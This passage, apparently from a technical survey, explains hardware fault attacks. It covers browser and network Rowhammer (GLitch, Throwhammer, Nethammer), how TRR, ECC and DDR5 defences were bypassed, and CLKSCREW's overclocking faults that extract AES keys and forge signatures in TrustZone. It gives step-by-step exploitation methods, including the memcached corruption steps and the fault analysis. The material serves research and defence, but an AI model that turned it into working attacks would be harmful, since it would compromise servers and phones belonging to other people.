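The researchers demonstrated the complete attack only on the Nexus 5. CERT/CC's *Integrated GPUs may allow side-channel and rowhammer attacks using WebGL ("Glitch")* (2018) notes that the phone dates from 2013 and received its last security update in October 2015. The other two models had too few vulnerable cells for the researchers to include in their speed measurements. But GLitch worked at the phone's normal memory refresh rate, and it bypassed CATT, a research defence that protects only the kernel's memory from Rowhammer,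 by corrupting the browser's own data instead.

### What browser makers changed

Microsoft responded to Dedup Est Machina by turning memory deduplication off by default. This blocked the attack's method of finding addresses but did not prevent the bit flips. Microsoft later restored deduplication but limited it to pages within a "security domain", a group of processes that already have full control over one another.

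Browser makers responded to timing attacks mostly by taking away precise clocks, but researchers kept finding new ones. After JavaScript's built-in clock became coarser, attackers used SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets threads share memory, to run a second thread as a continuous counter that the first could read. Browser makers disabled SharedArrayBuffer in January 2018 because of Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets by exploiting how processors run instructions early based on guesses.

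GLitch then used WebGL to build clocks. Frigo and colleagues achieved a resolution of 2.5 ns with one of them on a laptop running Firefox. Other WebGL functions, which let a script check whether the GPU has finished a task, provided resolutions of 400 ns in Firefox and 60 µs in Chrome. These also worked in two experimental browsers built to prevent precise timing. Chrome and Firefox responded by disabling high-precision timers, according to CERT/CC.

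Without a precise timer, a script has trouble finding contiguous memory, so its hammering is less precise. The hammering is no slower, because web pages can still use the GPU to read memory quickly. Frigo and colleagues recommended removing the timers but doubted that this would work for long, because a script can build a clock from almost any browser function that runs alongside it.

By 2022 browsers typically rounded JavaScript's clock to 1 ms, but they again allowed SharedArrayBuffer on pages that isolate themselves from other sites. Costi and colleagues assumed that the attacker's page met this condition, and used SharedArrayBuffer to build a timer. At the time, Firefox ran tabs from different sites in the same process, and so in the same security domain, if the user had enough tabs open. A malicious page could detect whether another tab had certain known data in memory if the victim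 had at least eight other tabs open and stayed on the page for 15 minutes. Firefox 94 closed this gap by keeping different sites in separate processes. The attack involved no bit flips and could only detect data patterns that stood in for particular websites, whereas Dedup Est Machina had recovered secret addresses.

Gruss and colleagues, like Frigo and colleagues, proposed limiting what a flip can damage. The operating system would keep page tables, or the memory that WebGL uses, away from other data and leave unused rows in between. This wastes some memory, and a flexible version would be more complex and could slow programs down. Browser makers can't repair the memory chips. Newer chips have built-in defences, but de Ridder, Frigo and colleagues (2021), in *SMASH*, used JavaScript to flip bits in DDR4 memory that had them.

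## Flipping bits with network packets

A malicious web page can hammer memory only after someone on the victim's machine opens it. In 2018, two research groups flipped bits by sending packets over a fast network to computers that ran none of the attacker's code. In *Nethammer*, Lipp, Gruss and colleagues (2018) noted that earlier papers on Rowhammer, including those that proposed defences, had not mentioned this possibility.

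### Reading memory through the network card

When an ordinary packet arrives, the network card writes it to memory that the operating system has reserved for the card. The processor then copies the contents to the application that needs them. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids this copying, which takes a lot of processor time on a fast network. The server application registers part of its memory, called a buffer, with the network card. A client on another machine can then have the card read or write that buffer without involving the server's processor.

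In *Throwhammer*, Tatar, Konoth and colleagues (2018) used RDMA to flip bits in another machine's memory. The attacker doesn't have to bypass the processor's cache, because an RDMA card reads directly from memory. A client can therefore make the memory chip repeatedly activate two rows by requesting the same two addresses over and over.

A server can confine its network card with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may access. Tatar and colleagues assumed their target had one. The IOMMU does not stop the attack, because the client reads only from buffers it has permission to read. The bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may hold other data.

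### How many packets it takes

Tatar and colleagues saw flips when they accessed memory 560,000 times in a 64 ms refresh window. Whether a network can deliver that many accesses depends on its packet rate. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, and the preamble and the gap between frames add the equivalent of 20 more, so each frame takes up 84 bytes, or 672 bits. Gigabit Ethernet can therefore carry at most about 1.49 million frames per second (10⁹ ÷ 672), or about 95,000 per refresh window. Ten-gigabit Ethernet can carry up to about 950,000 per window.

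The lowest threshold in the laboratory tests by Kim and colleagues was 139,000 activations. If each frame causes one access, gigabit Ethernet can produce only about two thirds of that number, while 10-gigabit Ethernet can produce almost seven times as many. Some memory is weaker, however, and in the Rowhammer.js tests bits flipped at 43,000 accesses per window, a rate that a gigabit link could reach.

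Real RDMA packets are larger than the minimum because they carry extra headers. At 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), Tatar and colleagues measured 11 million packets per second, or about 700,000 per window. An attacker who hammers from both sides has to split these between two rows. In the researchers' example, a bit flips after 300,000 reads of each aggressor row. Even if the packets alternate perfectly between the rows, the attacker needs 9.375 million packets per second (600,000 ÷ 0.064 seconds), which leaves little to spare at 10 Gbps.

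### Throwhammer: from bit flips to a server's memory

The researchers used two machines with Intel Core i7 desktop processors and network cards that could run at 10 or 40 Gbps. They chose DDR3 memory that had already shown bit flips in a standard Rowhammer test. A program on the server registered a large buffer for RDMA and filled it with ones or zeros. The client then requested data from pairs of addresses in the buffer, and the server periodically checked for changes. The buffer's physical location was hidden from the client, but Linux automatically put the buffer on huge pages, which made it possible to choose rows on both sides of a victim row.

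At 40 Gbps, the client flipped 464 different bits in one set of modules within 30 minutes, and 185 in another. At 10 Gbps, it flipped a single bit in the more vulnerable set, after almost 12 minutes. The client's threads were not synchronized, so several successive packets could access the same row while it was already open. Tatar and colleagues expected an optimized version to do better.

To show that the flips were useful, they attacked memcached, a program that many large internet services use to keep frequently needed data in memory. Clients store each item under a key. Memcached runs the key through a hash function, which turns it into a short number, and links items with the same number into a chain. Each item has a header with a pointer (a memory address) to the next item in its chain. The attack targets a version of memcached that supports RDMA:

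1. The client fills the server's available memory with 1 MB items that consist entirely of ones. Some of these end up next to the RDMA buffers.
2. It hammers the buffers, then retrieves its own items to see which bits have changed.
3. It looks for a vulnerable bit that would be part of a chain pointer if smaller items occupied the same space. It deletes the large item and stores smaller ones there, using keys that all have the same hash.
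4. It hammers again. The corrupted pointer now leads into the middle of another item, where the client has placed a fake header. Through this header, the client can read and write the server program's memory with ordinary memcached requests.

About 1.2% of flips were usable in this way. Finding a usable flip took 5.1 minutes on one set of modules and 19.2 minutes on the other. These times cover only the search, and the paper gives no time for the whole attack.

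The attack also faced a practical obstacle, because the RDMA version of memcached did not yet support the delete command that the third step relies on. Without it, the attacker has to fill memory with small items and hope that a pointer lands on a vulnerable bit. With the best item size, 0.2% of flips from 0 to 1 let the attacker take control of memcached, and 0.5% crashed it.

### Nethammer: letting the victim's software do the hammering

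Lipp and colleagues worked independently of the Throwhammer team and did not use RDMA. Their attacker floods the victim with tiny packets. The victim's kernel runs the same functions for every packet, so it keeps accessing the same memory. Most of these functions run once per packet, but the researchers found one that ran six times on some kernels.

They calculated that a 500 Mbit/s stream delivers about a million packets per second. At six accesses per packet, that is 393,216 accesses per refresh window, nearly three times the lowest threshold Kim and colleagues found. One access per packet would have produced less than half the accesses needed to reach that threshold.

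The attacker cannot choose which addresses the kernel accesses, so double-sided hammering is not possible. But bits can still flip if the kernel happens to access two rows in the same bank. Repeated access to a single address can also be enough with many newer memory controllers, which close a row early without waiting for a request to another one.

The cache is a bigger problem, because it would normally hold data that the kernel uses this often. Nethammer works only if something on the victim's machine prevents that. The code that handles packets might flush the data from the cache, use instructions that bypass the cache, or use memory that the system never caches. The remaining possibility is Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), which limits how much of the cache a program or virtual machine may use so that it does not slow down others on the same server. If the limit is tight enough,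 the packet-handling code keeps pushing its own data out of the cache.

In a later version of the paper, Lipp and colleagues report these results:

| Victim machine | How accesses got past the cache | Bit flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop, Core i7-6700K | Flush instruction in the network driver | One every 350 ms |
| Server, Xeon E5-1630 v4 | CAT, with the smallest possible share of the cache | 45 per hour |
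| Server, Xeon D-1541 | CAT | 0 to 11 in four hours, depending on when the controller closes rows |
| Nexus 4 phone | Uncached memory | None in 12 hours |

The highest rate depends on the flush instruction, which is the least likely condition. In the open-source code they examined, the researchers found only one network driver that used the instruction, and it was outdated.

CAT is more plausible. The researchers found that 12.7% of the dedicated servers for sale at Hetzner, a hosting company, had a Xeon processor and memory without error correction. That figure is at best an upper limit for Hetzner, since it includes servers that may not have had CAT switched on or may not have had vulnerable memory. Customers who rent a whole server also have less need to ration its cache than a cloud provider with many customers on one machine.

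Uncached memory is common on ARM devices, but the phone's network adapter reached less than 16 Mbit/s, far too slow to flip bits. The researchers did flip bits on one of the Xeon servers when each packet caused one access to uncached memory.

Nethammer flips bits at random. In the tests, the flips crashed programs, froze machines and left one system unable to boot. An attacker who wants more than disruption can make a useful flip more likely by filling the victim's memory with targets. For example, some servers that host software projects let anyone request their users' public keys, and each request loads a key into memory. If 4,096-bit RSA keys fill 80% of memory, a random flip has a 79.7% chance of changing the large number n in one of them. The attacker requests all the keys again, finds the changed one and tries to calculate a matching private key, as in Flip Feng Shui. Lipp and colleagues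 report no success rate for this attack, so their evidence is much stronger for sabotage than for a takeover.

### How close the attacker has to be

Neither group attacked a machine across the internet. Lipp and colleagues flooded the victim from two machines connected to it through a gigabit switch. Tatar and colleagues produced a single bit flip at 10 Gbps and concluded from this that company and university networks were fast enough for the attack.

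These attacks are remote in the strictest sense, but the attacker still needs to find a server with vulnerable memory and have a fast network connection to it. For Throwhammer, the server must also accept the attacker as an RDMA client, so the most plausible starting point is another machine in the same data centre. An attacker might be able to rent one, since Microsoft Azure and a smaller provider, ProfitBricks, already offered virtual machines with RDMA in 2017. Lipp and colleagues objected that RDMA cards were expensive and that only a few cloud providers used them.

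### Guard rows around network buffers

Existing software defences were poorly suited to stopping Throwhammer. ANVIL, a research defence, monitors the processor's performance counters for signs of hammering, but these counters do not record the addresses that a network card accesses. CATT protects only the kernel, so ordinary applications like memcached remain exposed.

Tatar and colleagues therefore wrote ALIS, a memory allocator that leaves unused guard rows around network buffers. An RDMA client can directly access only these buffers, so any bit flips it causes should land in the guard rows and do no harm.

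Finding the right rows is difficult because consecutive addresses do not always lie in consecutive rows. On one AMD system, the memory controller switches between two memory channels every 256 bytes, so even one 4 KB page occupies rows in both. ALIS reserves a block of memory and uses the controller's addressing formula to work out which rows the block covers. It rejects rows that the block covers only partly, keeps the complete rows at the edges as guards and gives the application the rows in between.

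In long tests with different hammering strategies, no bits flipped outside the protected buffers. The main overhead comes when an application starts, because ALIS takes time to sort the rows. The guard rows also use some memory, but proportionally less for larger buffers. After startup, HERD, another data store that uses RDMA, handled 0.4% fewer requests per second, and memcached's response times hardly changed.

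ALIS guarantees only one guard row on each side of a buffer, which may be too few, because Lipp and colleagues saw flips in rows beyond the immediate neighbours. ALIS would also do little against Nethammer, which hammers whatever memory the packet-handling code uses.

### Network attacks since 2018

The Nethammer preprint claimed to present the first truly remote Rowhammer attack, but the later version drops the word "first". *Exploring the Horizon*, a survey of Rowhammer research (Naseredini, 2023), credits Throwhammer as the first. Researchers have published little on network Rowhammer attacks since.

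Only one later attack appears to flip bits through network traffic alone. *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2025) targets federated learning, in which many devices train a shared AI model and send their updates to a central server. The attack manipulates what the devices' sensors observe so that the server repeatedly updates the same parts of its memory. The paper reports a repeated update rate of around 70% and bit flips in the server's memory. The attack's intensity is hard to judge from the 70% figure alone, because a flip depends on how many times the server activates a row of memory within one refresh window.

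Newer memory may be part of the reason. *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) flipped bits with a device plugged into a PCIe slot or a Thunderbolt port, which can both give a device direct access to memory. The paper's first device sent a request every 117 ns, close to Throwhammer's one every 114 ns. It flipped bits in DDR3 memory but failed on a DDR4 module with Target Row Refresh (TRR), a defence built into the chips. An attacker had to hammer at least eight rows to flip bits in that module.

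Sending a request every 17 ns did not help either. The memory controller could look ahead over 21 waiting reads and serve those for the same row together, which reduced the number of activations. Dumitru and colleagues succeeded only after modifying the device to time its requests in steps of 8 ns. An attacker over a network has much less control over when packets reach the memory controller, so Throwhammer in its 2018 form would probably fail against such memory.

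## Memory defences and how attacks got around them

Memory and computer makers have tried four main defences against Rowhammer. They refreshed memory more often, built chips that refresh the rows next to frequently accessed ones, and relied on error-correcting codes. With DDR5, they also let the memory controller give chips extra time to refresh rows at risk. Each defence depends on some limit to what an attacker can do, and researchers have spent years testing those limits.

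### Refreshing more often

The simplest defence is to refresh every row more often, which gives an attacker less time to drain its charge. Firmware sets the refresh rate, so this works on memory already in use, and some computer makers issued such updates in 2015. It protects a machine only if an attacker cannot activate neighbouring rows enough times between refreshes to flip a bit.

Doubling the refresh rate didn't prevent bit flips in every module. The weakest module for which Kim and colleagues measured a threshold flipped after 139,000 activations, and halving the refresh window from 64 ms to 32 ms still leaves time for 640,000. To protect that module by refreshing alone, the controller would have to refresh it more than nine times as often as the standard requires.

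Memory can't serve reads from a bank while refreshing it, so every extra refresh slows access as well as using power. The refresh rate would also have to keep rising as cells shrink.

### Target Row Refresh

Target Row Refresh (TRR) is more efficient. A circuit inside the memory chip looks for rows that the controller activates unusually often and recharges their neighbours early. The chip normally does this when the controller sends a regular refresh command, about every 7.8 µs in DDR4.

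A bank has tens of thousands of rows, and a counter for each would take a lot of space on the chip. TRR circuits therefore track only a few rows at a time, or check only some of the activations. This is enough to stop attacks that hammer one or two rows as fast as possible, as all the early ones did.

*TRRespass* (2020) showed that an attacker can get around a chip's tracking by hammering more rows. If a chip can track four rows per bank and a program hammers ten, some victims never get their extra refresh. Using more rows means hammering each one less often. A 64 ms window fits 1.28 million activations, or 128,000 for each of ten rows. A victim between two of these rows is still disturbed 256,000 times, well above the threshold of the weakest module that Kim and colleagues measured. With 20 rows, the victim is disturbed 128,000 times, which is slightly too few for that module but may be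 plenty for a newer one.

The researchers wrote a fuzzer, a program that tries many semi-random inputs and checks for failures, to search for combinations of rows that caused bit flips. They didn't need to know how any particular chip tracked its rows. The fuzzer succeeded on 13 of 42 DDR4 modules, including some from each of Samsung, Micron and Hynix, which together had over 95% of the market. It also flipped bits on 5 of 13 phones.

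The other 29 modules may still have been vulnerable to patterns the fuzzer missed. It hammered all of its rows at the same rate, which helps a tracker that samples activations. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* describes Blacksmith, a 2021 attack that got past TRR with more sophisticated access patterns. Blacksmith accesses some rows more often than others, and at different points in the cycle between refreshes. If a chip tends to sample activations at certain moments, an attacker can access decoy rows at those moments and hammer the real aggressor rows in between. Blacksmith flipped bits in DDR4 modules that had withstood evenly paced hammering.

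TRR thus forced attackers to be more precise, choosing when to access each row as well as which rows to access. But they could automate the search for a working pattern, and once someone had found one for a type of module, a program could try it on other modules of that type.

### JavaScript catches up with DDR4

TRR was a much bigger obstacle for a web page than for an ordinary program. It was already hard for Rowhammer.js to evict two addresses from the cache fast enough, and an attack on DDR4 had to evict many more. It also needed more memory with a known layout and had to stay synchronized with the chip's refresh commands.

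SMASH, the 2021 attack by de Ridder and colleagues, dealt with these problems one at a time:

1. It chose aggressor addresses that compete for the same places in the cache. Reading some of them pushes out the others, so the script wastes few reads on addresses that serve only to empty the cache.
2. It split the many-sided pattern into pairs of rows, each around one victim. A pair fits inside a 2 MB page, so the script didn't need one very large contiguous block of memory.
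3. It mixed in reads that the cache could serve. These take up time without activating any row, which allowed the script to line up its hammering with the refresh commands.

The result was a complete attack on Firefox from JavaScript. Like Rowhammer.js, it still depended on the operating system placing the script's array on 2 MB pages.

SMASH used evenly paced patterns, so it worked only on modules vulnerable to them. Posthammer, which de Ridder and other researchers presented in 2025, brought uneven patterns to the browser. It also exploited a DDR4 rule that lets a busy memory controller postpone several refresh commands and send them together later. Since TRR acts when a refresh command arrives, postponement gives an attacker more time between repairs.

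Computer makers can turn off postponed refreshes. AMD lists this as a Rowhammer defence, along with ECC memory, faster refresh and, for DDR5, refresh management. Browser makers can do less, because both attacks consist of ordinary reads from a script's own array.

### Error-correcting memory

Many servers and some graphics cards use memory with an error-correcting code (ECC). The usual version stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, and can correct one wrong bit in each such group or detect two. When it detects two, the machine typically stops rather than continue with bad data.

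A cruder code shows why three wrong bits can be a problem. It stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the controller corrects it to match the other three. If two flip, there is a tie, so the controller detects an error but can't correct it. If three flip, the memory holds 0111, and the controller "corrects" this to 1111. Real codes are far more efficient, but three flips can likewise make a word look like a different valid word with a single error.

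This hardly matters for random faults, because three errors in one word are extremely rare. They are less rare under Rowhammer. Suppose that hammering can flip one cell in 10,000, scattered at random. About one word in 17 million would then contain three vulnerable cells. A gigabyte of memory holds 134 million words, so about eight would contain three such cells, while nearly a million would contain just one. ECC would remove all but a few of the attacker's targets in this example.

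The attacker also has to find these words without crashing the machine. Hammering blindly will usually flip two bits in some word, which crashes the machine, long before it flips three in a useful one. ECC therefore seemed to limit Rowhammer to little more than crashing servers.

ECCploit, an attack published in 2019 by Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, got around error-correcting memory by timing reads. A read takes measurably longer when the controller corrects an error, so the delay reveals that a bit has flipped even though the program receives the correct data.

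The attacker can then map the vulnerable cells one by one. Most of these cells flip in only one direction, so the attacker can fill a word with values that allow only one of its cells to flip. The controller corrects the error, so the machine keeps running, and the attacker notes the cell's position. After finding three suitable cells in the same word, the attacker stores data that allows all three to flip together.

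The attack requires knowing which three-bit errors the controller will miss, and processor makers didn't publish their error-correcting codes. The researchers reconstructed the codes with a custom hardware probe, among other methods. ARM would have called that bench work a shack or lab attack, but it has to be done only once for each type of controller, and the attack then runs as software.

ECCploit's test machines used DDR3 memory, which lacked the TRR circuits of later generations. An attacker facing both defences has to get past TRR and still produce bit flips controlled enough to defeat ECC, so ECC remains worth having. It also records errors, which gives an operator a warning when a server suddenly corrects thousands of wrong bits.

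### DDR5 and refresh management

DDR5 added refresh management, a defence that involves the memory controller. The controller counts how often it activates rows in each bank. When the count reaches a threshold, it sends an extra command that gives the chip time to refresh whichever rows seem at risk. Intel's *Rowhammer* explains that the controller gets the chip's refresh management requirements from the chip's mode registers, which store its settings.

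In this scheme, the controller guarantees only that the chip gets time for repairs after a certain number of activations, however the attacker arranges them. The chip has to pick the right rows to repair, so the controller doesn't need to identify the attacker's rows. Two extensions give the controller a larger role. Adaptive refresh management lets it select among thresholds, which trades speed for protection. Directed refresh management lets it specify the suspected aggressor rows, although Intel notes that the details still depend partly on the device and that the standard leaves some behaviour unclear.

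DDR5 proved harder to attack. ZenHammer, published in 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich, was the first public demonstration of bit flips on DDR5 in an ordinary computer, according to SecurityWeek. But it flipped bits on only one of the ten DDR5 devices tested. Kaspersky reports that manufacturers avoided disclosing their countermeasures, and that many people came to believe DDR5 had effectively solved the problem.

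*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that the DDR5 systems resisted attacks even without the extra refresh management commands, which pointed to better TRR circuits inside the chips. The researchers set out to reconstruct those circuits. They had far fewer blind spots than DDR4's, spread over many refresh intervals.

To exploit them, a program has to keep track of thousands of refresh commands and hammer only at the right points. On DDR5 the commands normally arrive about every 3.9 µs, so a sequence of a few thousand lasts around 10 ms. If the program miscounts even once, its accesses fall in the wrong intervals and the chip repairs the damage. When Phoenix detects that it has missed a refresh, it shifts its pattern to realign with the refresh commands.

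The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, tested 15 DDR5 modules from SK Hynix and flipped bits in all of them. They also built an exploit that gained root privileges on an Ubuntu PC with an AMD Ryzen 7 7700X processor and default settings. SecurityWeek reported in September 2025 that the fastest run took 109 seconds.

DDR5 chips also have their own small error-correcting code, called on-die ECC. The computer security group at ETH Zurich said it "does not stop RowHammer", according to The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025). On-die ECC mainly repairs the occasional weak cell, and an attacker who hammers long enough can produce more errors than it can correct.

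The team studied only SK Hynix modules because reconstructing the defences took so much work, and it warned against assuming that other makers' modules were protected. The effort required is some evidence that secrecy slowed attackers down, but only until one team had reconstructed the defences and published its work.

Tripling the refresh rate, to one command about every 1.3 µs, stopped Phoenix from flipping bits. It also reduced performance by 8.4% on SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of processor benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers consider per-row activation counters a better solution. Decoys can't hide an aggressor when every row has a counter, because the chip no longer tracks only selected rows. But the counters must be built into new chips, so they can't protect memory already in use.

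### AMD's change of refresh mode

Owners of existing DDR5 machines depend on firmware for protection. AMD published a security bulletin about Phoenix on 15 September 2025, according to Vulners' *Phoenix* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that AMD had released BIOS updates for desktop and laptop systems the week before. When the researchers announced the attack, they had not yet been able to check whether the fix worked.

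The updates let the memory controller use what AMD calls Mixed Refresh Mode. In the older Normal Mode, the controller refreshes memory in one way and then waits for a fixed time, tRFC1. Mixed mode adds other kinds of refresh with their own waiting times, tRFC2 and tRFCsb. Mixed mode is the default on AM5 boards, which take AMD's current desktop processors, if they have recent AMD firmware, according to Antipov (2026) in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, a Russian news report of 29 October.

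The change predated that report. By March 2026 a contributor to the German forum thread *AM5 AGESA/UEFI/BIOS Info & Laberthread* had posted a release note in which the board maker ASUS said the refresh mode had switched to mixed with version 1.2.8.0 of AMD's firmware. By April, Gigabyte was listing a fix for the Phoenix vulnerability "with mixed mode option". Board makers set their own defaults, so when a particular PC got the protection depends on its board and on whether the owner installed the update.

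Antipov writes in the headline that AMD slowed DDR5 down, but the report contains no measurement of this. Antipov notes that the 8.4% figure is for tripling the refresh rate, a different mechanism, and that PC Games Hardware, the German magazine whose article prompted the report, published no benchmarks of its own. Wccftech described Normal Mode as generally better for games, with differences that are "typically marginal". The slowdown is therefore probably small for most users, though nobody in these accounts measured it.

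Stability may be a bigger problem for people who tune their memory by hand. Settings that worked with the old mode can leave too little time for the new kinds of refresh, which may make the machine crash or fail to start properly. Some factory overclocking profiles could cause the same problem. Owners can return to Normal Mode, but they lose the added protection.

### Has anyone used Rowhammer outside a laboratory?

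Antipov says no Rowhammer attacks have been confirmed in real incidents, more than a decade after Seaborn and Dullien's exploits, and calls the practical threat to home PCs limited. Criminals have easier options, such as stolen passwords and unpatched programs, which work on almost any machine, while a Rowhammer exploit has to match the victim's processor, memory and operating system. In tests, the share of vulnerable devices ranged from one in ten for ZenHammer on DDR5 to all 15 SK Hynix modules for Phoenix. AMD also says that susceptibility varies with the memory device and its settings.

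The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a flipped bit leaves no malicious file behind and a failed attempt looks like a crash caused by faulty memory. Few investigators would check for Rowhammer after a desktop PC crashed. On servers with ECC, though, large-scale hammering should show up in the error logs, so the absence of reports is stronger evidence there.

Variation in hardware protects a chosen victim better than it protects users as a group. An attacker who will accept any victim can try the same web page on thousands of visitors. Cloud providers also buy servers in large batches, and a customer may be able to rent a machine, test its memory and look for a pattern that might also work on similar servers before attacking anyone.

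The argument that attackers have easier options is strongest for home PCs. It is weaker for well-maintained systems that run code from strangers, such as cloud servers and browsers, because those options are more often blocked there. The Phoenix team informed the major cloud providers in June 2025, three months before going public. Waiting for a confirmed case would be risky for those companies, because vulnerable memory chips stay in service until someone replaces them, whereas a software flaw can be patched within days of its discovery.

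## CLKSCREW: faults from a phone's own clock and voltage controls

Rowhammer corrupts data stored in memory, whereas CLKSCREW, an attack by Tang and colleagues, makes the processor itself calculate wrongly by running its clock too fast for its circuits. Their attack code ran in the normal part of a Nexus 6 phone and caused errors in the part that TrustZone protects.

### Why software controls the clock and voltage

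Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) saves energy by slowing a processor down when it has little to do. A circuit's switching power is proportional to V²f, where V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Lowering both by 20% roughly halves this power (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A task then takes 25% longer but uses 36% less energy.

Signals travel more slowly through a circuit at a lower voltage, so a faster clock needs a higher voltage. Chip makers therefore specify frequency and voltage in pairs, as Murdock and colleagues explain. The Nexus 6 has 15 approved pairs.

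The right pair depends on how busy the phone is, and the kernel has this information. A part of the kernel called the governor chooses a setting, and drivers write it to the registers of the hardware regulators. The Nexus 6's four processor cores share one voltage supply, but each core has its own clock. The driver sets a core's clock by choosing a multiple of 19.2 MHz. A multiplier of 138 gives 2.65 GHz, the highest speed the vendor advertised.

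### The timing condition

A processor holds intermediate results in flip-flops, tiny circuits that each store one bit and update it at every clock tick. Between two flip-flops, the signal passes through logic that does the actual calculation. The result has to reach the second flip-flop before the next tick:

T_clk ≥ T_FF + T_path + T_setup + K

T_clk is the time between clock ticks, and T_FF is the flip-flop's delay. T_path is the time a signal takes to travel the longest path through the logic. T_setup is how long the signal must hold steady before the tick, and K is a small constant that depends on the chip's design.

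Raising the frequency shortens T_clk. At 2.65 GHz a tick comes every 377 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and at 3.69 GHz every 271. Suppose the right-hand side is 300 picoseconds. At 3.69 GHz, the result arrives too late and the flip-flop keeps its old value. If the old bit was 0 and the new one should be 1, the processor continues with a 0. Lowering the voltage at an unchanged frequency has the same effect because it lengthens T_path.

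TrustZone's normal and secure worlds take turns on the same cores. A frequency that the normal kernel sets therefore also applies to the trusted code, and TrustZone does nothing to prevent this.

### Causing a fault without crashing the phone

Tang and colleagues first checked whether the regulators would accept unsafe settings. They tried voltages in steps of 5 millivolts and raised the frequency at each one until the phone froze or restarted. Nothing in the hardware stopped them from going well beyond the approved pairs of voltage and frequency. The lower the voltage, the less they had to raise the frequency to make the phone unstable. Limiting each setting separately would therefore not be enough, since a permitted frequency and a permitted voltage can still be unsafe together.

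To keep the attack code from corrupting itself, Tang and colleagues wrote a kernel driver that put it and the victim on different cores, and raised the frequency only on the victim's core. The driver also disabled interrupts there, so that the core would not switch to other work during the attack. Each attempt had up to four steps:

1. The driver runs the victim and attack code together five to ten times to clear leftover data from the caches.
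2. If the timing has to be very precise, the attack code watches for a recognizable moment in the victim's execution.
3. It waits by running an empty loop a chosen number of times.
4. It raises the victim core's frequency, holds it there briefly and restores it.

The last step has to be short because a core that runs too fast for long will corrupt more than the target. The AES attack raised the frequency from 2.61 to 3.69 GHz for about 39 µs, according to the slides by Tang and colleagues. The signature attack raised it to 3.99 GHz for only one pass of the loop, about 0.06 µs.

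### Recovering an AES key from TrustZone

AES is the most common method of encrypting data with a secret key. Tang and colleagues attacked the version that uses a 128-bit key and processes 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. Each round substitutes the bytes using a fixed public table, rearranges and mixes them, and combines them with bytes derived from the key. The last round skips the mixing.

The attacker in this test could ask an app in TrustZone to decrypt any message but could not read the app's key. The researchers had no access to a commercial app like this, so they wrote a textbook version. They loaded it into TrustZone through a known vulnerability in old firmware but did not use that vulnerability to extract the key.

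The attacker recovers the key using differential fault analysis. The attacker has the app decrypt the same message twice, once normally and once with a fault, and compares the two results. The fault should change a single byte as it enters the eighth round. By the end of the decryption, this error has spread to all 16 bytes according to fixed rules that the attacker knows.

In the last round, the app substitutes each byte and then combines it with a key byte k. Let c be a byte of the correct result and c′ the same byte of the faulty one. For any guess of k, the attacker can undo both operations and calculate how the two runs differed just before the substitution:

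S⁻¹(c ⊕ k) ⊕ S⁻¹(c′ ⊕ k)

Here S⁻¹ is the substitution table read backwards, and ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. The previous round's mixing step links these differences in groups of four, so any one determines the other three. A wrong guess for four key bytes will match all three only by chance, about once in 17 million (256³) guesses, so only about 256 of the 4.3 billion possible guesses for a group remain.

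The attacker does this for all four groups and then applies similar reasoning one round further back. This reduces the 2¹²⁸ possible keys to about 2¹², or 4,096, and a computer can try them all almost instantly.

The faults were precise enough for this attack. Of about 360 faults that Tang and colleagues observed, more than 60% affected exactly one round, and more than half of those single-round faults changed exactly one byte. Changing one byte at the start of the eighth round took 20 attempts on average. A desktop-class processor then took about 12 minutes to produce 3,650 candidate keys, including the right one.

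The test was easier than a real attack because the researchers' app reported its intermediate values, which showed where each fault had landed. Without those values, an attacker could still run the analysis on every faulty result, which would take at most four hours for 20 results. A commercial app might also check its results for errors, which the textbook version did not do.

### Loading an app with a forged signature

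The second attack targeted code that the phone's makers had written. Before TrustZone loads an app, it checks a chain of RSA signatures to confirm that the app comes from an approved source. Tang and colleagues wanted TrustZone to accept an app they had signed themselves.

As in Flip Feng Shui, the attackers changed the large number n in an RSA public key to a number n′ that they could factor, and calculated a matching private key. CLKSCREW changed n while the phone was checking a signature, whereas Flip Feng Shui changed a stored copy of the key. The phone's code reverses the order of the bytes in n before using it, and this step was especially prone to faults. Many of the wrong values looked like the result of the processor skipping instructions.

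An ordinary signature made with the new private key would still have failed, because the phone's code had calculated a helper value from the real n before the fault and then combined it with n′. The researchers had to work out a modified signature that cancelled the mismatch.

Timing was the hardest part. The phone checks four signatures in about 1.08 billion clock cycles, and the researchers wanted to cause a fault in the fourth check while the phone was reversing the bytes, which takes only 65,000 cycles. At 2.61 GHz, that gave them a 25 µs window in an operation that lasts 0.4 seconds.

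To find this window, the attack code monitored the cache that the cores share. It repeatedly ran dummy instructions stored in the same part of the cache as certain TrustZone code. When the dummy instructions suddenly took longer to run, TrustZone had just run that code and pushed them out of the cache. The gaps between these slowdowns formed a recognizable pattern shortly before the target step. The attack then used a statistical model to calculate from this pattern how long to wait before each fault.

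In 6,000 attempts, Tang and colleagues corrupted n 1,153 times, producing 805 different values, 38 of which they could factor. They chose one of those 38, in which two neighbouring bytes had changed, and prepared a signature for it. After that, the fault they needed occurred about once in 65 attempts, or roughly every half minute if an attempt takes no longer than the signature check itself.

This attack is stronger evidence than the AES attack that real phones are vulnerable, because the researchers did not write the code they broke. However, they again used the old security hole to read the corrupted values while tuning the attack. They did this on firmware from February 2016, but report that the relevant code was the same in the January 2017 version.

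### Why an attack from the kernel counts

CLKSCREW requires control of the normal world's kernel, but TrustZone is meant to stay secure even when an attacker has that control. The attack gives access to the few things TrustZone hides from the kernel, such as the copy-protection keys for films and the keys that other apps store there.

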